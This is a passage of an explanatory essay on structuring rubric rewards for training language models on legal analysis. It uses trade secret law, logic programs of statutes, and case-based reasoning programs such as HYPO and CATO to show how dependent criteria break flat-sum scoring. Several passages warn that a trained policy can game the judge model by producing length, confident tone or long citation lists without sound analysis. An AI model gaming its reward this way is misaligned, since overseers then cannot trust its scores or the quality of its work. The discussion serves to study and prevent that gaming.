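# Lessons from computational legal reasoning for structured reward specification

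## What a rubric reward is and how a legal claim is built

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. For each task, the trainers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model checks each answer against the criteria, a formula combines the results into one score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use the method for legal, medical and other expert work, where criteria are rarely independent. One criterion may matter only if another is met, or may stop mattering once an exception applies. The usual formula adds up the points without accounting for these dependencies.

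Law has the same difficulty and an older literature on it. The success of a legal claim depends on a set of conditions that are related to one another in fairly well understood ways, and since the 1970s AI and law researchers have expressed those relationships in forms a computer can process. Their work may give rubric writers a ready vocabulary for describing dependence. It may also bring problems, since attempts to encode law have a long record of failures as well as successes.

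### From criteria to one number

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a mechanical check of whether the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. No such check exists for a legal memorandum. The older approach was to collect many human choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. But Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a single preference label does not show which qualities the person cared about. A rubric states those qualities explicitly, which, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), makes it feasible to check quality where no verifiable answer exists.

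In each round of training, the policy, which is the model being trained, writes several answers to the same prompt (sixteen in *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The judge model scores each answer on each criterion, giving 0, 1 or a value in between. A formula combines the answer's scores into a reward. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each reward with the group's average and shifts the policy towards the answers above the average and away from those below it.

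The policy learns only from differences in reward within the group. If all sixteen answers meet a criterion, it adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't affect the comparison. If the judge model marks only five as meeting it, training pushes the policy towards whatever earned those five the mark, even if the judge was wrong. Some of the judge's mistakes are predictable, and Wolfe lists biases towards longer answers and the judge's own writing, among others.

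The commonest formula is the flat sum. In the notation of Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, each criterion i has a weight w_i and receives a score p_i between 0 and 1, and the reward is

S = (sum of w_i p_i) / (sum of the positive w_i).

A rubric gives positive weights to things an answer should do and negative weights to faults. Suppose a prompt asks for a memo on whether a company can sue a competitor over a stolen formula. The rubric might give weight 4 to deciding correctly whether the company took reasonable measures to keep the formula secret, 3 to analysing how the competitor got hold of it, 3 to working out the damages, and −5 to citing a case that does not exist. A memo that fully meets the first two criteria, half meets the third, and cites no invented cases scores (4 + 3 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.85. The same memo with one invented case scores 0.35.

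The formula assumes that each criterion is worth the same regardless of the scores on the others. Full marks on damages add 0.3 to the reward of a memo that has correctly found the competitor liable, but also to the reward of a memo that has misread the facts and calculated damages for a wrong that never took place. The second case is an example of false credit. The criteria are assumed to be independent in value, not statistically independent. Good memos may well tend to meet all the criteria together, and a flat sum can still score them correctly. But the formula cannot express a criterion whose worth depends on the score on another.

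*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, traces rubrics to educational testing, where examiners scored separate dimensions so that one strong impression would not colour the whole mark. Gunjal and colleagues likewise want each rubric item to be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it in isolation. These are good reasons to judge criteria separately, but they don't require a flat sum, which ignores how the criteria relate to one another. A judge model can score each item on its own, and the formula that combines the scores can still account for those relations.

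### The parts of a claim

An invented dispute introduces the legal terms. Harrow, a small manufacturer, sells a heat-resistant adhesive and has never published the formula. Six employees have access to it, and all have signed a promise not to disclose it. Harrow once showed the formula to a prospective customer who had signed no such promise. One of the six employees, an engineer, leaves for a competitor, Corbel, and takes a notebook of mixing instructions. Four months later, Corbel releases an identical adhesive. Corbel says its chemists bought a tin of Harrow's product and worked out the composition in the laboratory.

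Harrow, the plaintiff, sues Corbel for misappropriation of a trade secret. A court will grant such a claim if the plaintiff establishes certain conditions, called the elements of the claim. Most American states take the elements of this claim from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces with its official comments. Under the Act, Harrow must have had a trade secret and Corbel must have misappropriated it. Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Misappropriation covers acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty of confidence. Federal law, in the United States Code's *§1839.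 Definitions* (2021), has nearly the same wording but expressly adds that reverse engineering, working back from a finished product to the method behind it, is not improper.

Courts break a claim into issues, the questions someone must decide to reach the outcome. The North Carolina Pattern Jury Instructions, the state's standard wording for judges, show the order of these questions unusually clearly. The first question comes from *813.90 Misappropriation of Trade Secret* (2013), and the later ones come from *813.92*, *813.94*, *813.96* and *813.98* (2020).

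| Question for the jury | Who must prove it | When the jury reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information a trade secret of the plaintiff? | Plaintiff | Always |
| Did the defendant misappropriate it? | Plaintiff | After a "Yes" on the trade secret |
| Did the defendant get it by independent development, by reverse engineering or from someone entitled to disclose it? | Defendant | After "Yes" on the trade secret and on misappropriation |
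| Did the misappropriation cause the plaintiff loss or unjustly enrich the defendant? | Plaintiff | If the plaintiff has won the earlier questions |
| How much is the damage? | Plaintiff | If the plaintiff has won all the earlier questions |

If Harrow wins completely, the answers are Yes, Yes, No, Yes, and a sum of money. The "No" is the answer about a defence, which is a further fact that defeats the claim even though the plaintiff has proved its own part. Corbel's laboratory story is a defence.

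The middle column shows the burden of proof. Jurors in these cases go by the greater weight of the evidence, and the party with the burden on a question loses that question if the evidence leaves it open. The burden can decide a case, as it did in *Comet v. XP Power*. The jury awarded Comet $40 million after the trial judge told it that the defendant must prove that others could readily find out the alleged secrets. California law makes this a defence, but Comet had dropped its California claims to keep the case simple for the jury (Holland & Knight, 2026). Under the federal statute, information that others can readily find out is not a trade secret, so the plaintiff must prove that they could not. On 14 July 2026 (Farella Braun + Martel, *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?*), a federal appeals court threw out the judgment and ordered a new trial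 on the secrets in question (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not Readily Ascertainable*).

Courts also disagree about Corbel's defence. In North Carolina, Corbel would have to prove the laboratory work. Mondaq's *Burden of Proof and the Defense of Independent Development in Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2003 case under Pennsylvania law in which a federal appeals court required the plaintiff to prove that the defendant had not developed the technique independently. A rubric item such as "discusses reverse engineering" would fit a memo under either rule, so it would not distinguish between them.

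Elements and defences do little to explain how a jury gets from Harrow's signed promises and its one careless meeting to a verdict on "reasonable" efforts. For that step, researchers in AI and law use factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side without settling the matter. CATO, a program for teaching law students to argue from precedent, had twenty-six factors for trade secret cases. *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) lists them by the side they favour. Among those that fit Harrow, an agreement not to disclose, security measures, the use of restricted materials and identical products favour the plaintiff, while disclosure to outsiders and a product that can be reverse-engineered favour the defendant.

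Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues point out that because factors belong to particular issues, a party can lose a case but win on one of its issues. A plaintiff may lose because the information was not secret but still show that the relationship was confidential, and later lawyers can cite the decision on that point. The overall result is therefore a poor summary of which side was right on each issue, which matters for grading too.

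### How conditions depend on one another

The elements of a claim are conditions that must all hold. The Judicial Council of California, in *CACI No. 4401. Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), requires the plaintiff to prove "all of the following". If Harrow's formula is valuable but available to anyone who asks, Harrow has no trade secret, whereas a sum that weighted value and secrecy equally would give a score of one half.

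Elsewhere any one of several conditions is enough, and one of those alternatives may itself require several things together. In the model of Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues, a defendant has misappropriated information if it used the information and stood in a confidential relationship, or if it obtained the information by improper means. Harrow can argue both alternatives, from the signed promise and from the notebook, but needs to prove only one to establish misappropriation. A rubric that simply added up points for each argument would give credit twice for the same misappropriation, and would mark down a memo that proved only one argument, even if it proved it beyond doubt.

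An exception blocks a conclusion that would otherwise follow. The North Carolina Code's *66-152. Definitions* (2010) includes one in its definition of misappropriation, which covers taking or using a trade secret without consent "unless" the defendant got it through independent development, reverse engineering or a rightful source. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In California, a defendant can defeat a claim by proving that the misappropriation occurred more than three years before the suit. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4421. Affirmative Defense* (2024), the claim survives if the plaintiff proves that it had not discovered the misappropriation before then and could not have done so with reasonable diligence.

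An exception should count only when there is something for it to defeat. Adding a negative weight for the exception to a positive weight for the claim cannot capture this, whatever the two weights are. Suppose misappropriation has a weight of +1 and the exception −1. When both hold, the sum is correctly 0. When only the exception holds, the sum is −1, but it should still be 0. A defendant with an unnecessary excuse then comes out better than one who has no excuse and needs none.

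Two further kinds of dependence concern order. A prerequisite is a criterion that must be met before credit for another is deserved. Lv and colleagues give the example of a response that uses evidence well but fails on factual grounding. An activation condition determines whether another criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat makes sense only if the response gave clinical advice. Trade secret law has an activation condition for exemplary damages. Under the Uniform Act, a court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award, but only for wilful and malicious misappropriation. If Corbel acted in good faith, a memo doesn't need to mention the twofold limit. A flat sum with an item on that limit would still lower the score of a memo that omits it, because the item's weight stays in the denominator.

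The same condition can be a prerequisite for one party and an activation condition for another. North Carolina's jurors answer the question of misappropriation only if they have found a trade secret. The secret is a prerequisite for Harrow, whose claim fails without it, but an activation condition for the jurors, who correctly leave the misappropriation question blank if they find no secret.

Finally, some conditions are decided by weighing reasons against each other. No single precaution is necessary for secrecy efforts to be "reasonable", and hardly any is sufficient on its own. Jurors in North Carolina may consider the extent of the plaintiff's measures and any other factor the evidence supports. According to the official comment on the Uniform Act, courts do not require extreme and unduly expensive procedures to guard against flagrant espionage. Degree also matters. In one case that Al-Abdulkarim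 and colleagues examine, a court held that a secret was not readily ascertainable because an attempt to extract it had taken more than two thousand hours without producing a working product.

A weighted sum seems to fit best here, since it too lets a strong point make up for a weak one. But the weights can't be fixed, because six signed promises may be ample for a firm of Harrow's size and negligible for one with ten thousand employees. The drafters of the first model jury instructions for federal trade secret claims faced the same problem. Cooley's *Sedona Conference Publishes Model Jury Instructions on DTSA's 10th Anniversary* (2026) reports their worry that any example of a reasonable measure, out of context, could favour one party. They offered judges a choice between a list of relevant examples and a separate statement of each side's contentions, and urged them to tailor either one to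 the case.

### A failed claim and a failed analysis

All these relations hold between conditions in the law. A rubric grades writing about the law, and its structure can differ from the law's.

If Harrow's formula had instead sat on an open shared drive and nobody had promised to keep it confidential, Harrow would have no trade secret and its claim would fail. A memo deserves full credit if its writer reaches this conclusion, advises against suing, and adds a sound analysis of the notebook in case a court disagrees about secrecy. If the writer instead calls Harrow's precautions adequate, the client gets bad advice, even if the notebook analysis is equally good and the damages are carefully calculated.

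Under the earlier short rubric, with weights of 4, 3 and 3, the flat sum gives the sound memo 0.7 and the unsound one 0.6. The gap is small because the sound memo loses three points for not calculating damages, even though none are owed. Without the damages item, the sound memo scores 7/7 and the unsound one 3/7.

Copying the structure of the claim into a rubric could produce a much worse result. Suppose the first criterion said "establishes that Harrow took reasonable measures", as the plaintiff must in court, and the formula withheld all other credit until the memo met it. The sound memo would get nothing, while the unsound one would get full marks if the judge model accepted its assertion without checking it. The rubric writer can avoid this by wording the criterion as a test of the analysis, such as "correctly decides, on these facts, whether the measures were reasonable". Lv and colleagues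 define their criteria this way, as conditions that the response either meets or does not.

Even with the right wording, a dependence in the law need not carry over to the grading. There is no misappropriation without a secret, but a memo that gets secrecy wrong may still discuss the notebook competently. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and a colleague who corrected the mistake could still use the discussion. There is less reason to give credit for the damages calculation, since it was only meant to value a liability that does not exist. Other dependences arise only in the grading. For example, a memo that states the wrong test for reasonable measures cannot apply the test properly, but that dependence does not correspond to any element of Harrow's claim.

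The timing also differs. On the open-drive facts, there is no trade secret. This follows from the prompt and holds for all sixteen answers, so the rubric's author can settle it in advance and leave out the damages item. Whether a memo noticed the absence varies by answer, so only the judge model can settle that, when it grades the memo.

This division fails on the original facts. Given Harrow's signed promises and its one careless meeting, competent lawyers could disagree about whether its efforts were reasonable. A memo needs a damages calculation only if it finds those efforts adequate. Whether the damages criterion applies therefore depends on the memo's own conclusion, which the rubric's author cannot know beforehand.

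## Theory: elements and exceptions written as rules

Legislators had already written down many such dependences, so some of the first programs in AI and law translated statutes into logic. One of the earliest was TAXMAN, which the legal scholar Thorne McCarty presented in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977. It applied US corporate tax rules to a description of what a company had done with its shares and property.

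Lawyers tend to find corporate tax harder than the assault and contract cases of their first year of study, but corporate tax is easier for a computer, as McCarty explained in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* (1980). A share is a legal invention, and a programmer can list its owner's rights to the company's earnings, assets and control. An assault case looks simple to students only because they already know how people hurt one another, by accident or on purpose, with or without good reason. In 1980, a programmer had to write all of this knowledge into the program. A judge model has picked up much of it in training, so a rubric can leave more unsaid than TAXMAN could, but it still has to state how the conditions combine.

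### From the text of an Act to a rule

The best-known translation of a whole statute came from Imperial College London. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) rewrote most of the British Nationality Act 1981 in the logic behind Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The result had about 500 rules.

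Section 1(1) concerns people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Such a person is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. A Prolog rule has a single conclusion and any number of conditions, all of which must hold. In a simplified notation, with capital letters standing for any person or date, the provision becomes three rules:

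```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_UK(X) and birth_date(X, D)
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and qualifying_parent(X, D)

qualifying_parent(X, D) if
    parent(P, X) and citizen_on(P, D)

qualifying_parent(X, D) if
    parent(P, X) and settled_on(P, D)
```

Conditions joined by "and" go in a single rule. An "or" requires a second rule with the same conclusion, and two more rules define both fathers and mothers as parents. A child can therefore qualify for citizenship in four ways, but qualifying in more than one way has no additional effect. A rubric can treat alternatives the same way by counting only the highest score among them.

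The program works backwards from the question. In one session, a user asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule with that conclusion, tries each condition in turn, and prompts the user for facts that no rule supplies, such as the name of Peter's father. At any point the user can check why the program is requesting a fact, and at the end can see the chain of rules behind the answer.

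These rules were a first attempt, and later parts of the Act required changes to them. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register if they are not already citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record which subsection had made a person a citizen, and when. Another provision counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate if the parents marry after the birth. "P is a parent of X" therefore had to become "P is a parent of X on date D", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues report that whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck". A rubric writer who drafts criteria one at a time runs the same risk, because a later criterion may depend on a detail that an earlier one left out.

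### How a program handles "unless"

Under section 11(1) of the Act, certain holders of an older citizenship became British citizens on the day the Act came into force, "subject to" the exceptions in section 11(2). The program puts the exceptions into a separate rule, which concludes that a person is "prevented" from becoming a citizen. The main rule also requires that the person is not prevented. The program counts this condition as met when every attempt to prove that the person is prevented fails.

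Programmers call this negation as failure. It depends on a closed-world assumption, under which the program treats anything it cannot prove as false. That suits most exceptions, because people don't normally have to show that no exception in a statute applies to them.

The same device can express Corbel's defence. Suppose a rule concludes that Corbel misappropriated the formula if Corbel used it without consent and nobody can show that Corbel got it by reverse engineering. If Corbel offers no evidence from its laboratory, the attempt to prove the exception fails and Harrow's case stands. If Corbel did not use the formula without consent, the exception changes nothing, so the rule avoids the problem with negative weights.

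The rule also assigns the burden of proof, and as written it follows North Carolina. To follow the Pennsylvania decision instead, the programmer would make the absence of independent development an ordinary condition, which Harrow would have to prove.

Some uses of "unless" cannot be handled by treating failure to prove something as proof that it is false. Section 1(2) treats a newborn baby found abandoned as born in the country to a parent who qualifies, "unless the contrary is shown". A programmer might write this as a rule that the baby is a citizen if nobody can show that its parents did not qualify. Sergot and colleagues found that the two negatives in this rule need different treatment. If the program reads both as failure to prove and has no information about the parents, it cannot prove that either one qualified. It then concludes that they did not qualify, takes this as the contrary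 being shown, and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The second negative has to mean that someone has positively established that the parents did not qualify, so the program raises that question only once both parents have been identified.

Rubrics should also distinguish silence from denial. A memo that never mentions Harrow's signed promises and a memo that wrongly says there were none both fail the criterion "identifies the signed promises". If the rubric also has a penalty for misstating the facts, only the second memo should receive it. If a judge model records only "no" for each memo, that record doesn't show which one to penalize.

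Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* discusses section 40, which allows the Secretary of State to deprive people of citizenship in two situations, but only if satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski adds this condition to both of the rules that grant the power. It would be a mistake to write it as a separate rule, "if the Secretary of State has deprived someone of citizenship, then the Secretary of State is satisfied". The program would then infer from any deprivation that the Secretary of State was satisfied, and the condition would never block anything. A judge model makes a similar mistake if it takes a polished damages calculation as a sign that the memo got liability right. The liability analysis has to limit the credit for damages, and the judge has to assess it on other evidence.

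Kowalski also points out that negation as failure treats every definition as a complete list, whether or not the drafters meant it to be one. The proposed remedy is to treat a list as complete only where its author has declared it so. The same declaration would be useful in a rubric. If a rubric lists theft and bribery as improper means and a memo argues convincingly for deception, the rubric needs to specify for the judge model whether those two are the only acceptable answers or just examples.

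### A rule with a shared condition

The Dutch law on wrongful acts combines all these relations in a compact example. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) writes articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code as one formula and uses it to test whether neural networks learn the rule behind a set of decisions. A person has a duty to repair someone's damage if and only if five conditions all hold. The conditions depend on ten yes-or-no features. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

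| Condition | When it holds | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| c1, causation | The act caused the damage | cau |
| c2, imputability | The act is attributable to the person by common opinion, by law or through fault | ico ∨ ila ∨ ift |
| c3, unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten norm of conduct, or it broke a statutory duty or infringed a right without justification | vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus) |
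| c4, damage | Someone suffered damage | dmg |
| c5, purpose | The act did not break a statutory duty that was meant to prevent some other kind of harm | ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp) |

The ten features allow 1,024 combinations, and the duty exists in 112 of them.

The feature vst, breach of a statutory duty, appears in both c3 and c5. It can make the act unlawful, but it also makes the statute's purpose relevant. Suppose that causation, fault and damage are certain, that breach of a statute is the only possible ground of unlawfulness, and that the statute was not meant to prevent this kind of damage. The claim must then fail, because c5 is false if the defendant broke the statute and c3 is false if not.

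Suppose a judge model scores each condition separately and puts the probability that the defendant broke the statute at 0.5. It scores c3 at 0.5, because the act is unlawful only if there was a breach, and c5 at 0.5, because that condition holds only if there was none. With equal weights, the flat sum is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8, even though the claim cannot succeed. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which is closer but still wrong. Both formulas treat the uncertainty in c3 and c5 as separate, when both conditions depend on whether there was a breach and can't both hold. The correct method is to score the breach once, evaluate the whole rule with and without it, and weight the two results by their probabilities, which gives 0 here because the rule fails in both cases.

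The same problem arises in grading a memo. Suppose the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent this damage, but the memo concludes that there was no breach. The memo is wrong on unlawfulness. It is right on the purpose condition (c5), but only because finding no breach left no statute whose purpose needed checking, so a flat sum would give it undeserved credit. If the statute had some other purpose, the same misreading would make the memo wrong on both conditions, and a flat sum would count one mistake twice.

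Scoring the ten features directly and adding up the scores doesn't work either. Suppose causation, damage and imputability are present for each of four defendants. The first acted through fault and broke an unwritten norm, and the second is responsible by law and infringed a right without justification, so both owe repair. The third is responsible both through fault and by law but did nothing unlawful, and the fourth broke the norm and infringed the right without justification but is not responsible on any ground, so neither owes repair. The first two defendants have the same features between them as the last two, so the combined scores of the two pairs are equal under any set of weights. A weighted sum therefore cannot put both members of the first pair above a passing mark and both members of the second pair below it.

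Under the formula, a defendant who infringes a right without justification owes repair, but if the same act also breaks an unrelated statute, c5 becomes false and the defendant owes nothing. A court seems unlikely to release defendants from liability because they broke another law. The purpose test seems to belong inside the statutory branch of c3, so that an irrelevant statute does not count as a ground. With that change, the breach would appear only once and c5 would be unnecessary. A feature that two criteria share may reflect a real dependence in the subject or a misplaced condition.

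### Where the rules run out

Each of the ten features is itself a legal question. Sometimes the whole dispute is about whether an act broke an unwritten norm of proper conduct, but the formula needs the answer as an input. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty about whether a general word applies in some cases. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers roller skates.

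The British Nationality Act contains vague terms, including "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues let the program treat these terms as satisfied and state that assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Someone else still has to decide whether Peter is of good character, which is the difficult part.

Adding more rules can postpone the difficulty. *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon, 1989) discusses a rule of British social security under which a late claim for benefit fails unless the claimant shows "good cause". Past decisions establish that being confined to the house by sickness is good cause, except where the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. Decisions may also show that a twelve-year-old child counts as such a person and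 a three-year-old does not, which leaves the case of a six-year-old unsettled. To decide that case from first principles, a program would need a model of child development and perhaps the distance to the post box, none of which is in the legislation. Rules added in this way give sufficient conditions for "good cause", but they never cover every case of it.

A program could at least recognise when it has reached such a point. Anne Gardner's 1987 program, which analysed whether an exchange of messages had formed a contract, sorted questions into easy and hard before trying to answer them. Roughly, a question was easy if the rules and common-sense knowledge gave an answer and no known example supported a different one. It was hard if the rules gave no answer or the examples conflicted. For hard questions, the program laid out the competing answers without choosing one. In later work, Gardner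 says it is widely agreed that a realistic model of legal reasoning needs cases as well as rules.

A rubric writer can use this sorting to decide whether to specify an answer. Whether Harrow had a trade secret is an easy question on the facts with the open shared drive, so the rubric can state the answer. The question is hard on the original facts, and there the rubric should accept either conclusion and test the reasons given for it.

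In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) describe a statute as a set of definitions that eventually reach terms the statute does not define. Those terms become the issues in a case. Deciding them requires weighing reasons for each side, which rules alone cannot do, but once the issues are decided, strict rules lead to the outcome. Bench-Capon and Atkinson place the nationality program entirely in the rule-based part, since it models the legislation and leaves out how courts interpret its terms.

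Even the strict part can be challenged. Bench-Capon and Atkinson list three objections: the rule omits an exception that applies, the rule demands something unnecessary, or someone has decided an issue wrongly. The first two are good tests for a draft rubric. In their trade secret examples, a rule omits the exception for an employee who was the sole developer of the information, and another rule still requires misappropriation after the plaintiff has shown use of the information and a confidential relationship.

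### Following the structure of the source

The nationality program followed the Act's layout closely, a practice researchers call isomorphism, so that a reader could check each rule against a section. Bench-Capon gives several reasons for doing this. Translating a text is easier than drawing knowledge out of an expert. The rules will cover rare cases as well as common ones, because legislation is meant to cover all cases, whereas experts tend to think of the situations they have met. When Parliament amends a section, the programmer can find the rules to replace. And an explanation that cites the statute is itself a legal argument.

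Bench-Capon imagines a program that guesses people's nationality from their accent, dress and bearing, as an experienced immigration officer might. It could be very accurate, but nobody could use it to apply the law, because none of its reasons would count as legal reasons. A rubric can have the same flaw. Length, confident tone and a long list of authorities may all be common in good memos, and criteria that reward them may agree with expert grades on a sample of ordinary answers. But these features don't make a memo right, and a policy in training can learn to produce them without the analysis.

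A rubric is also easier to repair if each criterion names the provision or decision behind it. For example, if a rubric for federal trade secret memos has a separate criterion for the burden of proof, tied to the federal definition, its writer can quickly correct who must prove what after the appeal decision in *Comet v. XP Power*. If one broad criterion covers "the legal standard", the writer has to find and rewrite the relevant part, and may overlook it.

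Rules that follow the text closely can be harder to write and run. The Act sometimes refers to people who "would have" become citizens if they had not died, and Sergot and colleagues had to reconstruct the implied conditions and write them out as extra rules, which they call "extremely tedious". Kowalski deliberately departs from the text of section 40. Stating the prohibition separately is more natural, but copying the condition into both rules makes them simpler to run. The Dutch formula's odd result may also come from following the text, since the civil code puts the purpose test in its own article and the formula makes it a separate condition. A rubric writer could keep one version for lawyers to check and derive a second from it for scoring. Bench-Capon notes that some working systems succeeded while paying little attention to isomorphism, so it is better understood as an aid to checking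 and upkeep than as a requirement.

### The objections of the time

The legal scholar Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in his 1986 article "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) restates his argument that judges interpret legislation in a social setting, so a program that keeps only the written rules leaves out most of the law. He traces the programmers' confidence to the law schools of the day, which had taken from Hart a simple picture of law as a body of rules. He also argues that the programs' "if … then" misrepresents what "if" means, and that systems advertised as working were usually little more than "a list of boxes to tick".

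The argument about "if" is the weakest of these. Leith equates the programs' rules with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. But Sergot and colleagues treat the Act's counterfactual clauses as a separate difficulty that their ordinary rules cannot express directly. Blaming Hart is also a little unfair, since he gave lawyers the idea of open texture.

The objection about interpretation is much stronger, and the programmers had conceded part of it in advance. Sergot and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. They chose the Act partly because it was new and courts had not yet complicated it. Leith himself reports that Sergot later rejected most or all of the attack. The modest version of the project has lasted. In *Logical English for Legal Applications*, Kowalski,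 Dávila and Calejo (2021) write the same kind of rules in a restricted form of English. But the concession limits what anyone can infer from the nationality program, because an Act with no case law was close to the easiest test available, and McCarty had already observed that the most important legal rules are the open-textured ones.

Ronald Stamper, who had designed a rival language for legislation, accused logic programmers of using "fat predicates" and so inventing private languages, as Bench-Capon reports in *Humpty Dumpty, Private Languages and Logic Programmers*. A condition such as "has a parent who qualifies under 1.1" packs a whole phrase into one label. Prolog treats the label as only a string of characters, so its meaning has to come from other rules or from the user who is asked whether the condition holds.

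A rubric is a checklist, and many of its items contain fat predicates, such as "correctly decides whether the measures were reasonable". The judge model can read these words and apply them to the memo, which no program of the 1980s could do. A user therefore no longer has to answer every open question, but how to answer them remains unsettled. If the rubric gives no guidance on "reasonable", the judge model may draw the line in different places for different memos, and the policy will learn from the inconsistency.

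## Theory: factors, issues and the force of precedent

Lawyers work out what a word like "reasonable" means largely by comparing a new dispute with decided ones, but cases with very different facts can be alike in law. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon recalls a line of decisions in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous but didn't look it. A program that matched cases by their everyday descriptions would be unlikely to group them.

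### From dimensions to factors

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, compared trade secret cases along thirteen dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of a case that can favour a side to a greater or lesser degree. One was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Another was the plaintiff's security measures, which had eight values ranging from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. But ten of the thirteen dimensions had at most two values. HYPO held 33 cases, and usually only four or five dimensions applied to each.

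A dimension applied only if certain facts, which HYPO's designers called prerequisites, were present. The disclosure dimension, for example, applied only if the plaintiff had disclosed confidential information to an outsider. In a rubric, this would be an activation condition, not a prerequisite, because a plaintiff who has told no outsider hasn't failed a test about disclosure.

The program took its name from Rissland's work on hypothetical cases, which vary one dimension to find where the answer changes. For example, one might ask whether Harrow would still have a secret if it had shown the formula to ten customers, or to a hundred. Bench-Capon thinks the finished program made less use of this idea than its designers might have hoped. The idea would suit rubric writing, where an expert can often say at what point an answer changes without being able to define the criterion.

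Ashley later built the teaching program CATO with Vincent Aleven, replacing HYPO's dimensions with twenty-six factors, thirteen for each side. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) explain in *Precedential Constraint* that a factor is present when a case lies within a range of a dimension that favours one side. Harrow and Corbel could use HYPO to argue over how many disclosures it takes to damage a claim, but in CATO an analyst decides this before the argument starts, by marking "secrets disclosed to outsiders" as present or absent.

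Specialists can disagree about whether a factor is present in a case. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the plaintiff had occasionally shown drawings of parts to a few outsiders, and the court held that this did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. Bench-Capon and Atkinson use the case as an example of too few disclosures for the factor of disclosure to outsiders to apply. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) marks the factor as present but outweighed by the plaintiff's security measures. Harrow's single meeting with a customer can be read in the same two ways. A criterion that required a memo to "weigh the disclosure against the security measures" would penalize the sensible conclusion that the factor is absent and there is nothing to weigh.

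CATO's factors also form a hierarchy, with five issues at the top, eleven abstract factors below them and the twenty-six factors at the bottom. A lower factor is a reason for or against the one above it. For instance, an agreement not to disclose is a reason to find an express confidentiality agreement, but a later waiver of confidentiality cancels that reason. Other conflicts have no general answer. If a defendant deceived the plaintiff but also reverse-engineered the product, whether the defendant used questionable means may depend on the particular facts.

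The table sorts Harrow's factors by issue, following the allocation that Bench-Capon and Atkinson use.

| Issue | Factors for Harrow | Factors for Corbel |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | None yet | Product open to reverse engineering |
| Did Harrow maintain secrecy? | Agreement not to disclose; security measures | Disclosure to outsiders |
| Did Corbel use improper means? | Use of restricted materials | Actual reverse engineering |
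| Did Corbel use the information? | Use of restricted materials; identical products | Actual reverse engineering |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | Agreement not to disclose | None |

"Valuable" here depends partly on whether others could easily get the information, so the possibility of reverse engineering belongs in the first row. Corbel's claim that it actually did the laboratory work belongs further down because it concerns how Corbel got the formula.

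### Citing, distinguishing and rebutting

Neither program decided cases. Each produced arguments in three steps and left the verdict to the user.

The first step is to cite the precedent most similar to the new case in which the party in the arguing side's position won. HYPO ranked one precedent as closer than another only if it shared with the new case every dimension that the other shared, plus at least one more. In a dispute over blind rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two, but HYPO did not rank the first higher because its three did not include both of the other's two. Three small similarities may matter less than two large ones, and HYPO had no weights to compare them.

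Harrow might cite *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool*, which the plaintiff won in 1958. The defendant in that case also said it had reverse-engineered the product, but the court ruled against the defendant because it had used restricted materials to do so. The case shares five factors with Harrow's: security measures, restricted materials, identical products, a product open to reverse engineering, and actual reverse engineering.

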